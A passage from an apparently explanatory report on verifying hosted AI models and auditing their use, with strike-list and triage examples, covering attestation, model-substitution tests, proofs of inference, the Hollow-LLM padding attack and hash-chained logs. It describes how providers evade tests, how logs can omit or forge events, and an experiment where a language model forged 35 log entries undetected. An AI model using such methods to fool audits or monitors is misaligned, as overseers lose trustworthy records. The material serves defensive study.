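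The proof assumes that the provider does not tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues think this is reasonable because a provider caught tampering would lose far more business than it could gain. Often the provider also runs the software that imitates the module for each virtual machine, and then the evidence also depends on the provider's honesty. Sakurai objects that the module is one more component to attack and adds about 300 to 550 milliseconds to each check.

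An alliance of blockchain projects runs a registry that is also named Proof of Cloud. People visit a site and confirm that a provider controls particular processors. The alliance plans to add Rezabek and colleagues' method and continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither when the Ritual employee wrote the review.

Proof of location makes a rented server more like a guarded one, because a contractor could no longer serve the strike list from a machine in its own office while claiming to use a major cloud. The customer still has to trust the provider's staff, and the provider's government could order the company to cooperate in secret, which is a serious concern for a foreign defence ministry. A machine's location also does not protect it from a software attack such as Fabricked, in which the cloud host is the attacker.

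For especially serious decisions, a customer could run the model on TEEs from two makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this for audits. They note that it makes a false result harder to produce but the model easier to leak, since breaking either TEE would expose it.

### What a sound attestation leaves open

If nobody has stolen a key and every check passes, headquarters knows which software the server loaded. If that software has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take control of it later without changing the start-up measurement. The report, like a signature, is also still valid if the approved model contains a backdoor.

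Attestation also doesn't verify that the inputs are true. If the camera photographs a plywood launcher, the TEE hashes the photograph, runs the approved model and signs the result, and every hash is correct. The same happens if a hospital's monitor reports the wrong patient's blood pressure. With a design like *PAL\*M*, an investigator could later prove which photograph or reading the model received, but would need evidence from outside the machine, such as a second sensor or a witness, to find out that it was false.

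## Can a user check a remote model without trusting its hardware?

A user who does not trust a provider's hardware can compare the model's answers with those of a trusted copy, or ask the provider for a mathematical proof of each answer. Comparison takes little computation, but it is sometimes wrong and a provider can evade it. A proof is much stronger evidence, but producing one takes dozens of times as much computation as generating the answer.

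### Evidence of model substitution

A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, so a provider who charges for the large one has a motive to run the small one instead. Gao, Liang and Guestrin looked for such substitutions in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected answers from commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and tested whether the answers could have come from the same distribution as those of the original weights. Their measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. If a service runs the original model, its answers should match original answers about as closely, on average, as original answers match each other. Of 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send prompts), 11 failed the test, as Bruckner recounts in *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

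A mismatch does not prove fraud. Many providers serve compressed copies of a model, which give some different answers, so Gao and colleagues also compared the services with compressed copies. Bruckner adds that updated weights and stored answers can be innocent explanations too. A customer who paid for the uncompressed model and received a compressed copy did not get what they paid for, but this is different from receiving another company's model.

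The evidence is worse for unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. The study began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through a remote service, 21 used an unofficial one. Searching public code for those services' addresses revealed more papers and services, bringing the total to 17 services in 187 papers.

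They then tested three popular services, each offering eight models. LLMmap, a tool that identifies models by their answers to chosen prompts, compared these 24 endpoints with a list of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the right model only loosely. On two of the services, the model advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a free model with 9 billion parameters. When the researchers ran LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the advertised model was running and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, testing 24 endpoints would be expected to produce fewer than one false alarm.

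Endpoints that passed the test could also perform poorly. Those sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model on all three services, yet they answered about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, so these results provide little evidence of how often an established contractor to a hospital or an army would cheat.

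### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A customer can test an endpoint statistically by sending the same questions many times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, then measuring how much the two sets of answers differ. The endpoint fails if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Bruckner uses questions with one-word answers, such as a request for a random number. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The distance between two sets of answers is

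D = U(M) − ½[U(P) + U(Q)], where U(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here P holds the share of each answer from the trusted copy, Q holds the shares from the endpoint, and M is the average of the two. U measures how unpredictable the answers are. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. Suppose a customer asks each of two questions 100 times:

| Question | Trusted copy | Endpoint | D |
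|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | Heads 90, tails 10 | Heads 50, tails 50 | 0.147 |
| Pick a number from 1 to 10 | 7 every time | 7 and 3, 50 times each | 0.311 |

The average distance is 0.229, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject this endpoint and a threshold of 0.3 would accept it. Lowering the threshold catches more substituted models but also rejects more endpoints that serve the claimed model, because two samples from the same model differ by chance.

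Bruckner asked 165 models ten questions in four languages. The typical distance was 0.140 between two samples from one model and 0.463 between different models. It was 0.227 when two providers served the same model, so the endpoint in the example could well be serving the claimed model with different software.

The usual summary of such a test is its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed substitutes are equally common. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, or about 600 queries. It rose to 9.5% with 240 queries and 10.6% with about 120. Even for expensive models, 240 queries cost only a few cents.

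When most providers are honest, an error rate of 7.3% can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve a substitute model. The test would catch about 46 of them but also wrongly flag about 69 of the 950 honest endpoints, so three in five alarms would be false. A failed test is therefore grounds for investigating a provider but not for cancelling its contract.

The substitutes missed in Bruckner's figures were entirely different models. A compressed or backdoored copy of the right model would probably be harder to detect. The method does not cover models that always reason privately before answering. It also needs a reference that the customer trusts, which for a closed model usually means the developer's own service.

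### Providers that recognise a test

A provider can run the advertised model for the auditor and a cheaper one for everybody else. It might recognise the auditor by their account or by their use of published test questions. Bruckner proposes rewording the questions each time and mixing them with ordinary traffic, since there are many ways to ask for a random colour. No experiment has yet confirmed that rewording leaves the results unchanged.

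Asking a provider for evidence about a real answer may not reveal that it substituted another model. In SVIP, an earlier scheme, the provider returns data from inside the model when a customer requests it. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that a provider could answer with a substitute, wait for the request, and only then run the advertised model to produce the data.

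Liu's remedy makes the provider commit before it knows what the customer will check. For every token, the provider records which internal features of the model were most active. It combines the hashes of these records into one hash and sends that with the answer. The customer then picks a few tokens at random, and the provider must reveal their records, which have to match the hash and look like the advertised model's activity. Liu tested 17 substitute models, some of them trained to imitate the advertised one. All 17 got past an SVIP-style check, but the new check caught every one. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together. The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, so the method's performance on much larger models is uncertain.

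However, the hash does not prove that the recorded activity produced the answer. A provider could run both models, taking the records from the advertised one and the answer from the other. This costs nearly as much as honest service, so a provider who only wants to save money would gain little. But an enemy who has taken over the strike-list server would gladly accept that cost if the false list hid a depot from the officer.

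If the provider cooperates, an auditor can mark a model's text in advance. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. The auditor trains an add-on that makes each model use words from a secret list slightly more often. If genuine summaries of a certain length contain 60 listed words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 35 almost certainly did not come from the marked model. But only the summary is marked, so a provider that generates summaries and answers separately could attach a genuine summary to a substitute model's answer.

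### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a committed set of weights produced this output from this input. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then sends a proof with each answer, and the customer runs

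Verify(A, x, y, C, π) = accept or reject

where A is the model's public architecture (the number and size of its layers), x the input, y the output, C the commitment and π the proof. A sound system accepts only if some weights match C and make A turn x into y. Changing one word of the output, or one weight, makes the proof fail.

The customer can check the proof without repeating the model's work because two different polynomials agree at only a few points. For example, x² + 1 and x² + x are equal only at x = 1. The provider expresses the whole calculation as equations between polynomials, and the customer checks them at random points. If the provider has cheated anywhere, at least one equation is false, and checking it at a random point will almost certainly reveal that. In practice, a hash of the earlier parts of the proof determines the points, so the provider cannot choose ones that would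 hide an error.

Proofs take a lot of computation because they cover every intermediate number, which comes to about 600 billion values for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). *Sable* is a proof system that runs on a single GPU. For a model of the same size and 4,096 tokens, it generated a proof in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. That was 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, but 40 to 64 times faster, per parameter and token, than zkLLM, a leading system from 2024. At this price, a hospital that triaged 300 patients a day with one such request each would pay about $19 a day for proofs. The clinician could see the ranking immediately and the proof a minute or two later.

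Sable's proofs cover a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. The provider has to serve this simplified version. Its top-ranked next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions, and simplified Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. The proofs are large, at about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check. Because they are not zero-knowledge, an observer could work out secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg intends the system for open-weight models.

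Closed models need a system that hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one, FlashProve, and proposes using it to catch routing services that secretly swap models to save money and attackers who alter the text on its way to the user. The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. A proof is about 19 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary use.

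By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. Solberg also notes that a reply somebody has cut short passes as a valid shorter reply. A strike list cut off after the sixth site would therefore still verify. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point where the model stopped.

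Both systems require the provider to change how it runs the model. Song (2026) is trying to avoid that in *FlashProve-Next*, so that companies could prove answers from their existing services. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet completed the argument that this version hides the weights.

Checking a sample of the calculation takes far less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals those along a few paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a calculation that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove. A provider that changed only a few values would have a better chance of going undetected than under a full proof.

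### The Hollow-LLM attack

A valid proof can cover weights that have almost no effect on the model's output. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes a provider that advertises a large model and commits to weights of the right size, but most of those weights are padding around a small model.

The trick relies on how language models are built. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

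x → x + F(x)

If a layer adds F(x) to its input x and all its weights are zero, F(x) is zero and x passes through unchanged. A provider can therefore add any number of these empty layers to a small model without changing its answers. It can also make each layer look wider by storing copies of its values, so that (2, 5) becomes (2, 5, 2, 5), and using only one copy at the end. The provider runs only the small model when answering customers. If someone asks for a proof, it fills in the zeros and copies, and every equation in the proof holds.

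Gong and colleagues tested this with zkGPT, another proof system. They declared a model with 6 layers of 512 values each as one with 12 layers of 1,024. The system accepted the proofs, which took about as long to produce as those for a real model of the declared size. But the real model took 2.4 times as long as the small one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate each token.

The attack affects systems in which the customer knows only the architecture and the commitment, such as zkLLM and zkGPT. It does not work when customers can check the commitment against published weights, as with Sable, where anyone can download an open-weight model and recompute the commitment. FlashProve came out after the paper, but since it hides the weights, its users presumably also need someone they trust to confirm which model the commitment represents.

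Gong and colleagues suggest only partial fixes. A provider could be required to prove that its weights are not zero, but this would add to the already heavy computation, and other padding could still pass. Auditors could send unusually hard prompts or switch off parts of the model to see whether the answers change, which would make cheating riskier but not impossible. The model could also run in attested hardware, but then the user would have to trust that hardware, which the proof was meant to avoid.

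How much this matters depends on what the customer wants from the proof. The paper's reviewers doubted that inflating a model's size would be profitable, because many users judge a model by its answers. The commitment still prevents the provider from changing the model later. If a hospital has tested the committed model and found it accurate, the model will give the same answers in use as it did in the test, even if its size is inflated. The hospital will have overpaid, but its triage queue will be unaffected. The risk is more serious when a customer accepts a commitment without testing the model behind it, because the weights could contain a backdoor.

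### Signed records of requests and replies

A provider can also sign each exchange, which adds almost no overhead but proves less. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signature to the replies of existing language-model services. The customer's software sends a request with a nonce. The provider hashes the request and the complete reply, then signs both hashes together with the nonce. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

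Many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. AEX chains the hashes of the numbered pieces, starting from the hash of the request. The provider signs the final value, so the check fails if a piece is missing, altered or out of order. This would catch someone who cut the strike list short in transit. It would also catch someone who attached an old answer to a new request, as in the experiment on tampering between a model and its user.

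Software between the customer and the model often changes requests for good reasons, for instance to add standing instructions. In AEX, each trusted intermediary signs a receipt that links the version it received to the version it passed on. The customer can then distinguish a declared change from a secret one, but can't tell whether the change was sensible.

If OpenAI signed its replies this way, a reseller could not pass off another model's answer as GPT-5's, and OpenAI could not later deny having sent a harmful answer. But the customer still has to trust the provider about how it produced the answer, because a dishonest provider can run a cheaper model and its signature on the result will still be valid. Guan states that AEX does not prove which weights the provider used, whether it added hidden instructions, or whether the answer is true.

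In tests of a prototype, checking a signed reply typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The prototype ran on one computer with a simulated model, so these times don't include network delays or the effects of heavy use.

### The checks compared

The table includes hardware attestation for comparison. Costs are those of the example named, or of the best-documented set-up.

| Method | What it establishes | What the customer must trust | Cost | Known failure |
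|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, as in Bruckner | The endpoint probably runs the claimed model | The reference copy, and that the provider treats tests like other requests | A few cents for 240 queries | 9.5% error rate; the provider can recognise a test |
| Committed internal records, as in Liu | Someone ran the claimed model, or something very like it, for this request | That the provider wants to save money | Up to 2.1% more running time | A provider willing to run two models |
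| Zero-knowledge proof, as in FlashProve | The committed weights produced the checked part of the output | The cryptography, the proof software, and whoever ties the commitment to a known model | 70 to 95 times ordinary use | Hollow or backdoored weights behind an untested commitment |
| Signed exchange, as in Guan | This provider sent this reply to this request | The provider's honesty about its model, and its control of the key | About a millisecond per reply | The provider signs a substitute's answer |
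| Hardware attestation | The server loaded the approved software | The chip maker, and usually whoever holds the machine | About 1 to 3% of speed when well configured | An attacker with physical access extracts the signing key |

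## What can an audit log prove, and what can it leave out?

Signatures, attestation and proofs of inference can show which model produced a ranking, but not what the officer saw on the screen or did about it. An investigator usually has to learn that from a log. Good methods exist for detecting later changes to a log's entries, but an event that nobody recorded is much harder to detect.

### What to record

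For the strike list, a useful entry would contain the following.

| Item | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Versions and hashes of the model, software and settings | Whether the server was using the approved ones |
| Inputs, such as satellite images | Whether an image was old or altered |
| Documents the model consulted | Whether somebody had edited the list of protected buildings |
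| Output as displayed | Whether the screen matched the model's answer |
| The officer's action | Whether the officer approved, rejected or never opened the entry |
| Time taken | Whether the officer could have read the sources |

The ranking shown on the officer's screen needs its own record, because a log on the model's server contains only the ranking the server sent. If an adversary reordered the sites before they reached the screen, the server's log would make it look as if the officer had ignored the correct ranking.

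*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm by AI agents, would also save the random seed, the sampling settings and every reply from other software. An investigator could then rerun the model with one item removed, for instance to see whether it would still have ranked a clinic first without a suspicious report.

Many logs add an entry only when something happens. *Decision Records* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, points out that such a log cannot show a permission that nobody used. Similarly, if a backdoor hides a depot from the officer, there is no strike to log. To investigate, somebody would need the full ranking, including the 390 sites that the officer never saw.

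### A chain of four entries

A log's hash chain works like the chain of measurements in hardware attestation, with log entries (eᵢ) in place of software components:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The example below replaces the hash function H with simple arithmetic. Each new hash is the last three digits of 17 times the previous hash plus the entry, and the starting hash is 1. The entries are the estimates of civilian harm that the officer saw for four sites. After the strikes, an adversary changes the second estimate from 12 to 2.

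| Entry | Original estimate | Stored hash | Estimate after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 021 | 4 | 021 |
| 2 | 12 | 369 | 2 | 359 |
| 3 | 0 | 273 | 0 | 103 |
| 4 | 7 | 648 | 7 | 758 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 359 for the second entry, but the stored hash is 369. If the adversary replaces that hash as well, the third entry no longer matches. However, the adversary can make the whole chain consistent again by replacing the remaining hashes too, so that the log stores 359, 103 and 758.

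A real hash function makes it impractical to find a false entry with the same hash as the true one, but it doesn't prevent this kind of rewriting, because anyone can calculate new hashes. Signing each entry stops an outsider who lacks the key, but the operator can sign the new entries too. Only an auditor who had kept the original final hash, 648, would notice the change.

Deleting the newest entries is easier still. Without the fourth entry, the first three verify exactly as before.

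### Merkle trees and independent checkpoints

A saved copy of a log's latest hash is called a checkpoint. Many logs calculate it with a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left, the root. If aᵢ is the hash of entry i, the root for four entries is

root = H(H(a₁ ‖ a₂) ‖ H(a₃ ‖ a₄))

To prove that the log contains entry 2, the operator supplies that entry along with a₁ and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint, without seeing the other entries. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough.

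*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a specification for public logs of website certificates, also describes a consistency proof. It shows that the current log still begins with every entry of an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

These proofs depend on who holds the earlier root. An operator who holds the only copy can rewrite the log, build a new tree and sign the new root. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own domain does not "remove the operator from the trust model". An independent party, such as a court or an outside auditor, therefore has to receive the checkpoints as the operator makes them.

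A dishonest operator could also show different people two versions of a log, as Laurie and colleagues warn, so people who hold checkpoints need to compare their checkpoints. In the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), other organisations check that a log is working correctly before adding their own signatures, and may keep a full copy of it.

The operator can still alter or delete entries made since the last checkpoint. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a logging system for AI agents in which up to several hundred entries at a time were waiting for a checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would reduce this number, and each takes little time to compute. A prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

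### Why an intact log may be incomplete

Checkpoints protect the entries that exist. Completeness, the property that a log contains every event it should, is a separate matter.

Suppose a defence ministry claims that an officer approved every strike in March. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle such a claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that a claim must first specify its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The auditor also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

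Two different histories of that March would produce the same log. In one, the system passed on two recommendations and the officer approved both. In the other, it also passed on a third without approval, and the ministry's software left that one out of the log. An auditor who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

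Signatures do not change this argument, because every entry in both histories is genuine. An outside checkpoint of those entries also matches both histories. Zhao therefore concludes that the audited party's own log can never prove that no violation occurred. The same is true of any records that a violation could leave unchanged.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. If the party could also invent actions, the auditor's task would only get harder. The second assumption is harder to meet in practice, because an outside recorder can make mistakes or collude with the operator.

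Disproving a claim takes less evidence than proving it. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment before an email is sent. If the mail gateway's records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete approval log has no entry for it, the claim that the firm followed its policy is false, whatever other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would have to match every email to an approval and show that the gateway had recorded every email.

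Even the disproof works only if the log is complete, because it treats a missing approval as evidence that none was given. In Zhao's example, the firm lost an hour of its approval log while moving data to new storage, so the log could not show whether an email sent in that hour had been approved. In another case, the gateway recorded four emails and the agent's signed log recorded three. The agent shared its account with other users, so the auditor could not tell whether it had sent the fourth.

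### An experiment with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment on coding agents. Such an agent's work is usually recorded by its harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced.

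The hash chain verified all 28 false records. Outside the harness, the researchers had also kept a ledger of the traffic to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's record revealed all 28 falsehoods. Omissions showed up as events found only in the ledger, and fabrications as events found only in the record.

The hash chain's result was inevitable because the harness calculated the hashes after writing the falsehoods. The ledger's test was also easy, since the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in five formats, and the comparison found 109 of the alterations. It also flagged 37 of 115 clean records at first, but only one after the researchers excluded more kinds of text that a harness can legitimately add or withhold. In a later test, they fixed every rule before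 the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for added or changed text flagged none of 84 clean records.

The researchers then asked a language model that knew the rules to add false entries. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. After a one-line change to the check, all 50 of its further attempts failed.

People who read only the harness's record did much worse. Three annotators judged each copy, and by majority vote they identified 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of clean ones. The most accurate AI reader identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

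A log can also omit events when there is no attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, discarded replies when the model requested several tools at once, and did not record doing so. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 records lacked requests the model had made. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

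For the strike list, an outside ledger would have to record what passes between the software and the model, and what reaches the officer's screen. The model's provider could supply part of this, for instance by signing its replies. When Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 exchanges, every one matched their ledger exactly.

If information is falsified before it reaches two separate records, both can contain the same falsehood. In 11 runs, the researchers changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model or the ledger received it, so the ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false result. They caught the change only because the ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, which showed that the test had failed. If an adversary falsified a blood-pressure reading at the monitor, the triage queue might have no similar evidence of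 the original reading.

### Recording at a gateway

One answer to Zhao's argument is to route every action through a gateway that records it. Racioppi (2026) describes such a gateway for AI agents in *Mandato*. A person first signs a mandate, a file that lists which tools the agent may use, within what limits and for how long. The gateway checks each request against the mandate, then permits it, refuses it or sends it to a person for approval. It adds every decision to a hash-chained log, which an outside service regularly timestamps.

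The tools accept requests only from the gateway, so in principle the agent cannot act without leaving a record. Racioppi has not yet measured whether this works. The targets are to log every request and to keep the delay for 95% of automatically approved requests within 5% of a typical tool's running time. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp.

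A gateway's log is complete only for what passes through the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026), another gateway design, closes off other routes by keeping all passwords at the gateway and making it the only exit from the agent's network. Sardianos and colleagues number the messages on each channel, so deleting message 57 leaves a gap between 56 and 58, but a message on an unwatched channel never gets a number. They concede that if an adversary controls the recorders within one organisation, only inconsistencies with another organisation's records can expose the adversary.

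It is easier to route every email through a gateway than every strike order. An officer could read the target list and give the order by radio, which the gateway would not record. A gateway between the software and the weapons would also have no record of the hidden depot, because nobody acted on it. A second recorder between the model and the screen would at least preserve the ranking that omitted the depot.

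### Recording before acting

A crash can also leave a log incomplete. If the system answers first and writes the record afterwards, a failure between the two steps leaves no record of an answer that somebody may already have used. Beshane's prototype waits until the record is on disk, then returns the decision with a signed receipt. An officer who kept the receipt could later ask the operator to produce the matching entry.

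With four requests in progress at once, waiting for the disk raised the median time from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut capacity from 27,193 requests per second to about 242. That is still fast enough for a strike list, even at the pace of the Iran campaign.

Shaw tested whether a system can keep its log complete when other parts fail by refusing to answer if it can't store a record. The system decides whether AI agents may carry out requested actions. Shaw ran it 70 times, sending 155,946 requests in all. Five runs had no fault. In each of the other 65, Shaw crashed the database, cut the network, filled the storage or caused one of ten other faults. Every decision that reached a user had exactly one record.

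For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm records before they were on disk, then crashed it five times. The database lost the records of seven decisions that users had already received. All five hash chains still verified, because the missing entries were the newest.

The guarantee limited one customer's log to about 58 decisions per second if 99% of answers had to arrive within half a second. When 0.1 seconds was added to each exchange between the system and its database, as would happen with a distant database, the rate fell to about one decision per second. All the measurements came from one laptop, and Shaw wrote both the system and the program that checked it.

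A log entry made before an action does not prove that the action followed. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision that never reached the user, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the user's software would have stopped waiting. An investigator who found a logged approval for a strike would still need other evidence, such as the aircraft's own records, to establish that the strike took place.

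The method also makes the log a point of failure. During the database crashes, Shaw's system refused more than 90% of requests, so an adversary who disabled the log could stop the strike list. Operators may accept this for strikes but not in an emergency department. For such cases, Shaw's software has a setting that lets work continue and stores a marker on the user's own machine, showing that an action took place without a recorded decision. With this setting, the triage queue could keep running, and the hospital would at least know which patients to review.

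These tests covered accidents but not sabotage. Beshane notes that anyone who controls the signing key can keep two versions of the history, and that an administrator can restore an older copy of the whole log that still passes its internal checks. Independent checkpoints are therefore still needed even when records are stored promptly.

### Deterrence, investigation and irreversible acts

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish preventing harmful actions from being able to account for them afterwards. Logs mainly serve the second purpose. They may deter an employee whose user account an investigator could link to an altered file, but they are less likely to deter an enemy state that expects to be blamed anyway.

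A good log helps investigators narrow down the cause of an error. If a strike hit a clinic, the entry could show whether the list of protected buildings was wrong, whether the model failed to use the list, or whether the officer saw a warning and approved the strike anyway. If the list was corrupted, investigators could find and suspend other recommendations that relied on it.

Reviewing the log after a strike cannot undo it. Sardianos and colleagues propose live alarms that could hold an action until a person signs for it, but a gap in numbered entries becomes visible only when the next entry arrives. By then the unrecorded strike may be over, and the alarm can only delay the next one. Errors in the triage queue are easier to correct, because a nurse who receives an alarm after ten minutes can reassess a patient who is still waiting.

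### Who can read a secret log

A complete log of the strike list would reveal which sensors an armed force uses, whom it intercepts and what it plans to attack. Few people outside the chain of command could be allowed to read it, and those inside may have reason to protect colleagues. Secrecy also limits outside review in civilian cases. Sardianos and colleagues note that when evidence from a proprietary system is used against someone, courts and companies routinely withhold it from that person.

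Cryptography lets outsiders check some things about a log without full access to it. A parliamentary committee could hold checkpoints without learning what the entries contain, although frequent checkpoints with entry counts might reveal the pace of operations. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts each entry separately and lets the operator disclose one at a time. With a Merkle tree, the operator can prove that a disclosed entry belongs to the log without revealing the rest.

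Publishing hashes of individual details is riskier. As Beshane points out, a hash does not hide a value with only a few possibilities. If a hospital published the hash of a patient's urgency level, anyone could hash the numbers 1 to 5 and see which one matched.

Selective disclosure also lets the operator choose which entries to release. A ministry could release the approval for one disputed strike and prove that it was genuine, while withholding a later entry in which the officer tried to cancel it. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the log, so even an inspector allowed to read every entry would need a second record to find what was missing.

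## Do people notice when an AI recommendation is wrong?

A log can prove that an officer approved a strike, but the approval is a safeguard only if the officer would have rejected a bad recommendation. Experiments give very different estimates of how often people reject bad recommendations. The rate depends largely on the type of error, what the person already knows, and whether they have anything to compare the recommendation with.

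### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias takes two forms, which *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a clinic because a target list labels it a barracks. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when a nurse leaves a patient with sepsis in the waiting room. Algorithm aversion leads people to make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice.

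An entry on the strike list might read "vehicle depot, 92% confidence, two sources, no civilians expected". An officer who sees only this summary can check that it makes sense, but a false summary can also make sense. To discover that the depot is really a clinic, the officer needs other information, such as the photograph, a separate map or personal knowledge of the town.

Omissions are harder to notice because the screen shows no entry to question. A nurse can look around the waiting room and see a patient whom the software ranked too low, but the officer has no similar way to see the 390 sites that were left off the screen.

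### Aircraft identification experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides a baseline from the general public. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Each person had five practice rounds and ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After answering, most received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

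People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. It was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no background in AI distrust it, while people with a little background trust it too much.

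However, the curve shows how much people relied on AI, not how well they recognised its errors, because changing an answer to follow correct advice is not a mistake. The participants also had little skill of their own, getting an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The paper also reports 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice,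 including those where it was right.

Kahn and colleagues found far more algorithm aversion than automation bias, with aversion in about 45% of rounds in both groups. That figure is probably much too high. They define aversion as keeping an answer that correct advice contradicts, but their totals seem too large to include only disagreements. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. Randomly right or wrong advice on a two-way choice would contradict the cadet in about half of those, or 262. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer. For the same reason, the 8.3% may understate how often cadets gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

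The gap between cadets and civilians is better established, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, the civilians took the test three years before the cadets, and AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after the analysis controlled for whether someone was a cadet or a civilian. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

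Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a good test record could make officers less likely to question a recommendation that somebody has corrupted since the test.

### Approving strikes with a replica targeting system

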